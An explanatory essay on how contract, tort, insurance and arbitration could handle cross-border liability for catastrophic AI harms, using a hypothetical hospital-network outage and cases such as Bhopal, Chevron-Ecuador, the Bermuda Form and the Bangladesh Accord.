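# Private law and insurance as channels for international governance of catastrophic AI risk

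## Private law and insurance in a world without an AI liability treaty

Private law governs claims between persons and firms, as distinct from the rules that a regulator enforces. Its relevant branches here are contract and tort. Insurance is relevant to both because the party that owes money has often bought a policy to pay it. Shipping, offshore oil and aviation firms have used these tools to handle accidents that cross borders, in some cases for decades before governments agreed on a treaty. Some legal scholars now look to the same tools for artificial intelligence because governments have no treaty on who pays when an AI system built in one country causes a disaster in others.

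Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability) trains a model in California and serves it to customers from a data centre in Ireland. An AI agent using the model malfunctions and disables the networks of several hundred hospitals in Germany and Kenya. Surgeons cancel operations, laboratories lose records, and some patients die. The harm could well exceed a billion dollars, a workable threshold for a catastrophic AI loss, meaning harm from an AI system to many people or firms at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) limits catastrophe to harm that exceeds what any single state can regulate or remedy, a higher and vaguer threshold.

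The widow of a patient in Nairobi could today consider suing the hospital, the developer or whichever customer set the agent to work. The hospital is nearest, but it may have done nothing wrong. The developer and the customer are probably both abroad, and she has no contract with either, so her claim against them would lie in tort, the law that lets victims claim damages for wrongs other than breach of contract. Most tort claims rest on negligence, which would require her to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. For some products and some dangerous activities the law instead imposes strict liability, under which she would still have to prove causation but the developer would owe damages however careful it had been.

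The developer holds the evidence for all this on its servers. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of firms that build and run them put claimants at a lasting disadvantage, and that recent reforms address this mainly within national or regional borders. The European Union has revised its product liability rules partly to ease the claimant's burden of proof, which may help the German families, but it is much less clear that this helps the Kenyan ones. The widow can sue in Kenya and then ask a court in California or Ireland to enforce the judgment, or she can sue abroad from the start, at greater expense and with some risk that the court declines the case. Separate rules, which vary by country, determine which court hears her case and which law applies.

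Much smaller disputes have already run into these difficulties. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but Tran notes that even one false statement about one man raised the questions of which court had jurisdiction and which law applied. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

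Unlike the widow, the Nairobi hospital may have a contract. If it bought software that runs on the model, the contract probably specifies the governing law and the court or private tribunal that will decide disputes, which removes a good deal of uncertainty. But the contract probably also caps what the supplier owes, often at close to the fees the hospital paid, and the supplier may be a reseller with few assets. A contract also binds only its parties, so in most legal systems the widow cannot enforce the developer's promises to its customers unless the contract was drafted to benefit people like her.

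### How insurance carries a loss

A firm that fears such claims can buy liability insurance, under which the insurer pays what the firm owes to others, up to a limit, in return for a premium. The insurer pays only if the firm is legally liable and no exclusion applies. An exclusion is a term that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover. By contrast, if a hospital insures its own equipment and income, its insurer pays the hospital regardless of who was at fault, and can then usually pursue the wrongdoer in the hospital's place.

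Insurers can make such promises because they pool risks. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. An insurer that covers them all should expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will differ from that figure by more than $20 million in only about one year in twenty, so a premium somewhat above $10,000 per clinic is enough. Now suppose the risk is instead a 1% chance a year that one faulty model causes a $1 million claim at all 10,000 clinics on the same night. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century on average.

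Insurers protect themselves against bad years by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, mostly from a small number of global firms. An insurer that sells a developer $200 million of liability cover might keep $20 million of the risk and pass the rest to reinsurers. The market's capacity is the most that insurers together will put at risk on one policyholder or one event. If the hospital victims win $3 billion against a developer with $200 million of cover, the developer must pay the other $2.8 billion itself, and the victims go uncompensated for whatever it cannot pay.

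All of this depends on a working insurance market. Tran warns that relying on private insurance where local markets are weak or badly regulated could deepen inequality between victims in different countries. In the example, a German hospital may well recover part of its loss from its own insurer within months, while a Kenyan hospital without such a policy would have to wait for the outcome of a foreign lawsuit.

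### International agreements on AI in December 2026

The agreement that comes nearest to helping is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which covers the effects of AI on human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified by the end of October,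 the convention could not take effect before February 2027. Kenya has not signed and could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

Even if the convention entered into force, it would do little for the widow. Article 9 requires each party to ensure that someone is accountable when AI systems damage human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists civil liability as one of several ways to do this, alongside criminal and administrative measures, and each state chooses its own. Article 14 covers remedies only for human rights violations, and only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them. The state provides these remedies through its existing legal system. No article makes a developer liable to a foreign victim or requires anyone to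 hold insurance.

The duties regarding private companies are looser still. Each party must address the risks that private actors create, but according to the same report it may do so through voluntary measures. The European Union has declared that it will meet this duty through its AI Act, which fines firms for breaches but gives victims no claim for damages. The Union never adopted a proposed directive on AI liability that would have dealt with civil claims. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights. It might therefore not cover harm that spreads from a developer's own laboratory. States could still add a liability agreement later, since the convention's preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues.

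At the United Nations, governments have so far created bodies to discuss AI and assess evidence about it. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that a scientific panel of 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. In July, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. Such a body cannot make a company owe money to another country's citizens, and neither can a General Assembly resolution, which on a matter like this amounts to a recommendation.

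A treaty on AI liability would require governments to agree on the risks, the safeguards, who should set those safeguards, and money. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on any of the first three. Governments are now divided even over recommendations. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Governments also have rival forums to choose from, since China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with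 29 signatory countries.

At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable. Both statements are voluntary and make no provision for damages or insurance. They may still matter indirectly, because a claimant in a negligence case could cite a company's published framework as evidence of what a careful developer does.

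### From a claim to an insurance requirement

So the widow, the hospital and the developer are left with national private law and whatever insurance someone happens to have bought. These can restrain a frontier developer only if several conditions hold in sequence. Victims need a claim they can bring before a court or tribunal. They must be able to collect the award, which usually means reaching assets in another country. The developer must fear that outcome enough to change what it does. An insurer must be willing to take the risk and must set conditions for cover, such as security measures or outside testing. Finally, some rule must require cover, because a developer that dislikes the insurer's conditions can otherwise go without.

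Each step depends on those before it, so the reductions in expected liability multiply. Suppose the hospital attack does $3 billion of harm. The victims have a 50% chance of finding a court that will hear them, a 50% chance of winning if it does, and can collect 40% of the award if they win. The developer's expected liability is then 50% × 50% × 40% of $3 billion, or $300 million. It will weigh its precautions against that figure, which is a tenth of the harm. Its insurer will price the policy on the same figure and have little reason to send inspectors. A government could make insurance compulsory and still achieve very little, because cover against a liability that hardly anyone can enforce is cheap and comes with few conditions.

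Tran suggests that as liability rules become stricter, private insurance would let AI firms compensate victims without first determining which of many firms was at fault. That seems right where the law places strict liability on one identified company. It does not seem to hold for liability insurance in general, because the insurer owes nothing until someone has established that its client is liable. A dispute among the developer, the customer and the reseller would become a dispute among their insurers.

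Tran uses political scientist Louis Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by their complexity and by the time available to respond. Private insurers have done best with simple risks, where it is clear who lost what. Attacks on critical infrastructure, like financial crises, are complex and leave little time to respond, and governments have tended to improvise in such cases, often separately. The hospital case clearly belongs in this category, which is a reason to doubt that insurers will cover it unprompted.

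The sequence is somewhat flexible. An insurance requirement can fill gaps earlier in it, for instance by requiring that the policy let victims claim directly from the insurer, or that the developer accept the jurisdiction of a particular court. Companies can also agree among themselves to accept liability, as oil tanker owners once did. But no one has yet filled these gaps for AI.

### Compensation and prevention

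Private law has two distinct aims, compensation and prevention. It moves money to people who have already suffered harm, and it gives firms that expect to pay for harm a reason to avoid causing it. Most work on responsible AI has dealt with prevention through regulation, testing and audits. Tran complains, with some justification, that this work has neglected what happens after harm is done.

A scheme can compensate victims without encouraging developers to take care, and vice versa. If Kenya paid the hospital victims out of general taxation, they would have their money, but the developer would have no more reason to be careful. A large fine payable to the State of California would give the developer a reason but would not compensate the victims. Insurance helps fund victims' claims. It also weakens the developer's reason to take care, because someone else bears the loss (moral hazard), unless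 the insurer offsets this through the premium and the conditions of the policy.

As harm grows, compensation fails first. It only moves resources from people who have them to people who have lost them, and a larger disaster leaves fewer resources intact to move. If losses exceeded what the developer and its insurers could pay, the money would have to come from governments, and Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. In the extreme case of human extinction, there would be no claimant, no court, and nobody a payment could help.

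This problem also weakens prevention, insofar as prevention depends on the fear of liability. A company that considers only its future liabilities gains nothing by reducing the chance of an event after which it will owe nothing. Liability can help prevent such an event only by deterring smaller disasters. If the flaw that lets an agent disable hospitals could also lead to something far worse, a developer that fixes it to avoid being sued by the hospitals reduces both risks. It is not known how often smaller and larger disasters share a cause, and a developer could guard thoroughly against every harm it might have to pay for while neglecting a danger that no smaller incident would reveal.

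## Which country's law and courts apply

For a claim against a foreign developer to succeed, a court must accept jurisdiction, choose which country's law to apply, and give judgment for the claimant. If the developer then does not pay, the claimant may receive nothing unless a court in a place where the developer has assets recognises the judgment.

### Jurisdiction

Suppose a California developer owns an Irish subsidiary that runs a data centre. A widow in Nairobi could sue in Kenya, California or Ireland. Kenya is cheapest for her, but the developer may not appear in court there if it has no office or property in the country. The developer is based in California, and American courts can hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its main place of business.

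Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a court may dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently, even if it has jurisdiction. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American claimant's. It also held that less favourable law abroad is not ordinarily a reason to keep the case.

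An Irish court has much less freedom to turn her away. The EU's Brussels I Recast Regulation lets claimants from anywhere sue a company in the member state where it has its seat. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court with jurisdiction on this ground cannot decline the case merely because a court outside the EU would be more suitable. The present regulation makes an exception for some cases already pending elsewhere. Dublin therefore looks like the widow's safest forum, but only for a claim against the Irish subsidiary, which may have only run a model that its parent designed and trained. She would have to show that the subsidiary was itself at fault or was legally liable for some other reason.

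The German families are better placed. They can sue the subsidiary in Ireland, or in Germany because the damage occurred there. German procedural law probably lets them sue the American parent in Germany too.

### Choosing the law of a contract

For the Nairobi hospital, which bought software, the applicable law depends largely on the contract. Courts in every EU country except Denmark apply the Rome I Regulation of 2008, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the Union. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law of any country, even one with no connection to them or their deal. But if everything else about the deal is located in a single country, that country's mandatory rules still apply even if the parties choose foreign law.

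Two further articles limit the choice. Under article 6, a business that directs its activities to a consumer's home country cannot use a choice-of-law clause to remove the protection of that country's mandatory consumer law. Article 9 preserves "overriding mandatory provisions", which are rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests, such as export controls. A court always applies its own country's overriding provisions, and could plausibly treat parts of the EU's AI Act as overriding.

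Each American state has its own rules on when courts must apply the law chosen in a contract. Many, including California, follow section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a summary of the law published in 1971 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 187, the chosen law applies to any point the parties could have settled by an express term. It also applies to other points, with two exceptions. The first is when the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and they had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. The second is when the chosen law would offend a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have governed without the clause. A hospital trying to avoid a clause choosing California law in a contract with a Californian company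 would have to rely on the second exception, which is hard for a commercial customer to prove. Consumers rely on the same exception, because section 187 has no separate rule for them.

### The terms that developers use

Developers have used this freedom in similar ways. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, apply Irish law to business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and California law to everyone else. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made the same division. A newer version took effect in January 2026, and its governing-law clause still refers to a separate definition of the applicable law, as quoted in *Governing law and exclusive jurisdiction for claims* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The new version also keeps mandatory arbitration and a cap on damages, according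 to the automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Mistral, the French developer, sets the governing law by region. Customers outside the Americas and Asia-Pacific get French law and the Paris courts (ConductAtlas, *Governing law for all other customers is France*, 2026), while Singapore law applies to those in Asia-Pacific (ConductAtlas, *Singapore Law Governs APAC Region Users*). ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* gives the cap. Google sells its models to businesses largely through Google Cloud, whose general terms apply California law to non-government customers, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in September. DeepSeek (2025) applies the law of mainland China to developers who build on its models, although its separate *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) have since taken effect, in April.

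| Developer | Governing law | Forum | Cap on the developer's liability | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (law and indemnities from the May 2025 text) | Ireland for EEA, Swiss and UK customers; California for others | Arbitration | 12 months' fees | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its applications, inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | Same division | Arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs and prohibited uses |
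| Google Cloud | California | California courts | 12 months' fees, or a small fixed sum if greater | Both sides give them; customer covers claims over its data and applications |
| Mistral | France; Singapore in Asia-Pacific; separate rule for the Americas | Paris courts where French law applies | 12 months' fees | Not established |
| DeepSeek (January 2025 text) | Mainland China | Courts at DeepSeek's registered office | 12 months' fees | Customer covers claims from its breaches and unlawful acts; DeepSeek gives none |

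The liability cap matters more than the choice of law. If the Nairobi hospital bought directly from Anthropic, paid $200,000 in the past year and lost $30 million in the attack, it could recover at most $200,000, less than 1% of its loss. Anthropic also excludes lost revenue and other indirect losses, and applies these limits to negligence and strict liability claims as far as the law allows. OpenAI's 2025 terms lifted its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Customers of both companies also give up class actions. When 25 or more claimants with similar disputes use the same lawyers, OpenAI's 2025 terms group them in batches of up to 50, so 400 hospitals would need at least eight proceedings.

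An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. Developers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property claims, such as that a model's output copies a protected work. For physical harm, it is mainly customers who indemnify developers. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a customer that built an application on the model had to reimburse OpenAI, without any cap, for third-party claims related to the application. California courts read such clauses narrowly when the company seeking reimbursement was negligent, but a hospital that deployed an agent could still face a demand for far more than OpenAI would owe it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf.

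A buyer with enough bargaining power can change these terms, but few hospitals could obtain the ones that US federal agencies have. In the agencies' version, which the government approved in April 2026, OpenAI accepts federal law, drops the customer's indemnity and removes the liability cap for injury or death caused by its negligence.

### Bystanders

None of these terms binds the widow. Her damages are not limited to the hospital's software fees, she does not have to go to arbitration, and California law does not govern her claim just because the hospital agreed to it. She cannot rely on the terms either, and OpenAI stated in its 2025 agreement that it gives no rights to third parties. If she sued OpenAI and won, the indemnity might entitle OpenAI to recover the money from the hospital, but it would not reduce what OpenAI owed her.

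Most victims of a catastrophe would probably be in her position, including hospitals attacked by an agent that someone else deployed. The main complication is that some victims will have an account with the developer for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap liability at the greater of $100 or six months' payments, for all claims "in any way related to" the services. A developer could argue that this covers a patient who once used its chatbot to plan a holiday. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, claiming that a man who had signed up for a trial of its streaming service had to arbitrate a claim over his wife's death after a meal at its Florida resort. It withdrew the argument after public criticism. Courts might well reject the developer's argument, and the EU's rules on unfair consumer terms weigh against limits on liability for death and injury, but nobody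 has tested the argument in an AI disaster.

### Choosing the law of a tort

Since bystanders have no contract, courts need other rules to decide which law governs their claims. In the EU, these rules are in the Rome II Regulation of 2007. Article 4 generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences are felt. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from either rule if the tort is manifestly more closely connected with another country. A court in Dublin would therefore normally apply German law to the German deaths and Kenyan law to the Kenyan ones, even though Kenya is outside the EU.

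Article 5 has separate rules for deciding which country's law covers damage caused by products. Unless the two sides live in the same country, the court applies the law of the first of these countries where the product was on the market: the country where the victim lived, the country where the product was acquired, or the country where the damage occurred. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen that such a product would be sold in that country can rely on the law of its own country instead.

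The sequence fits an AI agent badly. It is not settled whether a model offered over the internet is a product here, although the EU's revised product liability directive makes this likelier by treating software as one. If the developer had blocked access from Kenya and a customer elsewhere had released the agent, the model might not have been on the Kenyan market. The sequence would then not identify which law governs the widow's claim, and a court would probably return to article 4 and apply Kenyan law anyway.

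Article 14 lets the parties to a tort claim choose the governing law, but generally only after the harm has happened. Businesses may also choose beforehand if they negotiated the agreement freely, which is doubtful where a customer clicked to accept standard terms. The choice cannot prejudice the rights of third parties, so a developer cannot use its customer contracts to select the law for everyone its model might hurt.

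American courts are less predictable. A minority of states still apply the law of the place of injury almost automatically. Many others follow section 145 of the Restatement and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties. Their courts consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties are based and where any relationship between them was centred. In personal injury cases, they start from the law of the place of injury under section 146.

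California courts instead compare the interests of the governments whose laws might apply. They ask whether the two laws differ, whether each state has a real interest in applying its own, and, if so, whose interest would suffer more if the court applied the other's. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed on a California road sued Californian defendants. Mexican law limited damages, but the California Supreme Court found that Mexico had no interest in limiting what Californians paid, and it applied California law. The widow could make a similar argument if Kenyan law gave her less. Her case is weaker than the Hurtado family's because the death was in Kenya, and California courts usually give considerable weight to the place of injury.

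An attack on hospitals in 50 countries could bring 50 countries' laws into one dispute. Tran lists reliance on the law of the place and differing standards of compensation among the difficulties for cross-border private insurance. To price a policy, an insurer needs to study more than the law of the developer's home country.

### Bhopal and Ecuador

Two industrial cases show how the stages can fail. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An Indian company ran the plant, and Union Carbide, an American corporation, owned just over half of that company. Victims began suing in the United States within days, and about 145 lawsuits went before a single federal judge in New York. India passed a law giving its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government then asked the American court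 to keep the case because it considered India's own courts unable to handle it.

In May 1986 the judge sent the litigation to India under *forum non conveniens*, on condition that Union Carbide accept Indian jurisdiction and agree to satisfy any Indian judgment that met basic standards of due process. An appeals court struck out the second condition in 1987, partly because New York law already provided for the enforcement of foreign judgments. India claimed more than $3 billion, but in February 1989, before any trial on liability, its Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million. The authorities eventually accepted more than 500,000 claims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 per claim before interest. India's government later sought more money, and the Supreme Court refused in March 2023.

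In 1993, claimants sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, and the American courts finally agreed in 2002, by which time Chevron had merged with Texaco. The claimants sued again in Ecuador in 2003. In February 2011 a court in Lago Agrio awarded them about $8.6 billion, which roughly doubled when Chevron refused to apologise. Ecuador's highest ordinary court removed the doubling in 2013, leaving about $9.5 billion.

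Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, so the claimants had to enforce their judgment elsewhere. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that their lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, which included promising a bribe and secretly drafting the judgment. He barred its enforcement in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016. Courts in Brazil and Argentina refused to recognize the judgment. In Canada the claimants pursued Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, but Ontario's Court of Appeal held in 2018 that a subsidiary's assets do not belong to its parent. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in 2019.

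Chevron is a poor guide to how an honest judgment would fare, because of the finding of fraud. But the Canadian ruling did not depend on fraud, and it matters for AI developers because they also operate through local subsidiaries. A judgment against the Californian parent would not automatically reach the Irish company's assets, nor would a judgment against the Irish company automatically reach the parent's. Bhopal is probably the more relevant warning for the widow, because nobody had to prove that the foreign courts would fail. The move to India was enough to change the claimants' bargaining position, and a developer facing her in California would have good reason to try to move her case abroad.

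### Recognition abroad

If the widow wins in Nairobi, she can ask a California court to recognise the judgment under a state statute that does not require Kenya to recognise California judgments in return. The court will not retry the case, but it must refuse recognition if the Kenyan legal system failed to provide impartial tribunals or due process, or if the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction over the developer. It may also refuse for fraud or because the judgment offends public policy. A developer that never did business in Kenya would contest jurisdiction first. This stage is much easier within the EU, where the German families could enforce a German judgment in Ireland without first asking an Irish court to approve it.

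The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make recognition of foreign judgments more reliable worldwide. It took effect in September 2023, and its members include the EU (apart from Denmark), Ukraine, Uruguay and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom. So it binds France, where Mistral is based, and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is based, as well as Ireland, where American developers have subsidiaries. The United States signed in March 2022 but had not ratified by 2025, and China had not signed. The convention therefore does not help enforce a foreign judgment against the parent companies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek in the places where most of their assets probably are.

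Even between member states, the convention covers only some tort judgments. A court in one member state must recognise another's judgment only if the case had one of the connections listed in article 5. A judgment from the country where the defendant company is based qualifies. For death, injury and damage to tangible property, so does a judgment from the country where the act that directly caused the harm took place, wherever the harm occurred. A judgment from the victims' country does not qualify merely because they were hurt there. Even if Kenya joined, the widow would have to argue that the agent "acted" in Nairobi, rather than in the Irish data centre or in the office where a customer set it to work. Lost hospital records may not count as tangible property. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, and it excludes defamation and privacy claims. National law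 can be more generous, so a claimant who falls outside the convention may still succeed under it.

The practical consequence is that victims of a frontier developer would often do best to sue it at home, where its assets are. That is also where *forum non conveniens* is most likely to stop them if home is the United States. (Arbitral awards travel much more easily, under the New York Convention of 1958, but bystanders have signed no agreement to arbitrate.)

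### Exporting a safety standard by contract

One argument for relying on private law is that a choice-of-law clause can apply one country's standards in many others. California law already governs contracts with AI customers on several continents. If California courts ruled that a developer must test its models before selling them, a hospital in Nairobi with such a contract could benefit from that duty without any action by Kenya.

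This is true only of contract-law duties that the parties have not excluded. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims all implied warranties, and the other developers do much the same, so choosing California law gives customers abroad little implied protection. It also does not let a customer enforce the state's safety regulations. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, for instance, leaves enforcement of its penalties to the state's attorney general. A customer who wants a particular test done would do better to require it in the contract, which works under almost any governing law.

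Sceptics reply that firms will use the same freedom to choose the mildest law available. The rules allow this, especially Rome I, which requires no link with the chosen country. But the five developers mostly choose the law of their home or of a subsidiary's seat, and none has chosen an obscure jurisdiction known for leniency. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) applied California law to every customer, so the later move to Irish law for Europeans gave many of them a law closer to home. These choices are weak evidence of restraint, however, because a developer that can cap its liability at a year's fees under California, Irish, French or Chinese law has little to gain from searching for a milder one.

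Both arguments have limited relevance to a catastrophe, because most of the victims would have claims in tort. Under Rome II, the law of the victims' own country applies even to a developer abroad, though a judgment has practical effect only if someone can enforce it. Article 17 also requires the court to take account, as a matter of fact and so far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the developer acted. A developer sued in Germany could point out that it had followed every rule in California, but the German court could still find it liable under German law.

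## Arbitration as a way to enforce promises across borders

An arbitral award is a binding decision by private judges whom the parties agreed to use. Through arbitration, companies can make contractual promises that courts in most countries will enforce, and some of those promises could concern safety. Awards do nothing for bystanders, who did not sign the contract.

### From clause to payment

Suppose a Californian developer promises a French rival to have outside evaluators test each new model before release, and then releases one untested. Their contract contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to arbitrators instead of the ordinary courts. A good clause also states the number of arbitrators, the procedural rules and the seat, which is the arbitration's legal home even if hearings take place elsewhere. Courts at the seat can appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to, and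 a party that wants the arbitrators' award annulled must normally ask those courts.

If the seat is London, the French firm starts by sending a notice of arbitration. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. If the Californian firm sues at home instead, the American court must send the dispute to arbitration unless the clause is invalid. If the Californian firm does not take part, the tribunal can proceed without it. After written arguments, an exchange of documents and a hearing, the tribunal issues its award. It may order the developer to pay damages or to do something, such as admit the evaluators.

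If the developer ignores the award, the French firm can ask a federal court in California to turn the award into an American judgment. The firm can then seize money from the developer's bank accounts, as any creditor with a judgment could. If the award also orders the developer to do something, disobeying that order becomes contempt of court, and the judge can impose daily fines until the developer complies.

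### The New York Convention

The Californian court would enforce the London award because the United States belongs to the New York Convention of 1958. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (2024) page listed 172 parties in April 2024, among them China, Kenya, the United Kingdom and every EU member state. Article V gives the only grounds on which their courts may refuse to enforce a foreign award. The losing party can prove any of these:

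- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The losing party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decides matters outside the agreement to arbitrate.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its national law does not let arbitrators decide that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

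Under the New York Convention, a court cannot refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award because the tribunal made a mistake about the facts or the law. The winner also does not have to show one of the connections between the case and the original court that the Hague Judgments Convention requires, since the tribunal's authority comes from the parties' consent. The biggest advantage is that the New York Convention binds both the United States and China, while the Hague convention binds neither. In China, a lower court that wants to refuse a foreign award must first get approval from the courts above it, up to the Supreme People's Court. A French developer with a claim against DeepSeek would therefore rather have an arbitral award made in London than a court judgment from Paris.

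The United States and China apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes, so a safety contract should state that it is commercial. An award cannot exceed what the contract allows, so the liability caps in developers' customer terms apply in arbitration too.

### The Bermuda Form

In the mid-1980s many large American companies could no longer buy enough liability insurance. Courts had made insurers pay decades of asbestos and pollution claims under old policies, and insurers responded by raising premiums or withdrawing cover. In 1985 Bob Clements of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan helped 34 large companies create their own insurer, ACE, in Bermuda, according to AXA XL's *From Crisis to Catalyst*. A second Bermuda insurer, XL, followed in 1986. The policyholders supplied founding capital, according to the law firm Hunton's *The Bermuda Form and Arbitration of Disputes in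 London*. Boyer (2005), in *Book Review*, credits the policy's wording to Thorn Rosenthal, a New York lawyer whom Marsh hired.

The Bermuda Form provides excess cover, which pays only for losses above a stated sum. ACE's cover started at $100 million, according to the American College of Coverage Counsel. The form also lets a company group claims that share a cause. Suppose a defective drug injures 5,000 people and each claim costs $50,000. Each claim is far below $100 million, but together they cost $250 million, and the policy can cover the $150 million above the threshold. One faulty AI model could likewise cause many small claims that together exceed the threshold.

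The Bermuda Form sends disputes between insurer and policyholder to arbitration in London or Bermuda, under English procedural law and a modified version of New York law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Navigating the Bermuda Form*. New York law generally favors insurers more than the law of other American states does, according to Primerus, a network of law firms. The form favors insurers further by removing the usual rule that courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it.

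Awards are unusually final when a contract combines New York law with a London seat. English courts hear appeals from arbitrators only on questions of English law, so the losing party cannot appeal a mistake about New York law. In *C v D* (2007), an insurer that had lost a London arbitration planned to challenge the award in an American court. The English Court of Appeal upheld an injunction to stop it, because the parties had agreed, by choosing London, that only English courts could hear such a challenge.

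Reed Smith reports that most large American companies now buy their catastrophic liability cover on this form. A private contract has therefore governed very large risks for forty years, supported by only one treaty, the New York Convention. Conditions were favourable, though, because the companies that set it up badly wanted insurance and helped to shape its terms. The form also settles only who pays between a company and its insurer, so people the company has injured must still sue it elsewhere.

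### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually had more than 200 member brands and covered about 2.5 million workers.

The Accord was a contract with specific duties. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings, with deadlines for repairs. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs, agree commercial terms that made the work affordable, and stop buying from any supplier that refused. This gave factory owners a strong reason to comply even if they had signed nothing. Disputes between signatories went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and then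 to binding arbitration.

The unions began cases against two brands in July and October 2016. IndustriALL says the central question in the first case was whether the brand had enforced the repair deadlines and made repairs financially feasible for suppliers. The Accord's arbitration clause named neither a seat nor a full set of procedural rules, so the parties had to agree on both after the dispute began. They chose The Hague as the seat and the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body that provides staff and facilities for tribunals, administered both cases.

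According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the three arbitrators took office in February 2017 and in September rejected the brands' objection that the unions had not completed the steps required before arbitration. The ruling allowed the unions to pursue both factory repairs and hazard pay for workers (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2017). A hearing on the merits was due in March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018). The second settlement was for $2.3 million.

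The unions said the two settlements would secure repairs at more than 200 factories and $300,000 for a worker support fund, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). Both brands had met the settlement terms by June 2018, and the tribunal closed the cases in July without deciding whether either brand had broken the Accord.

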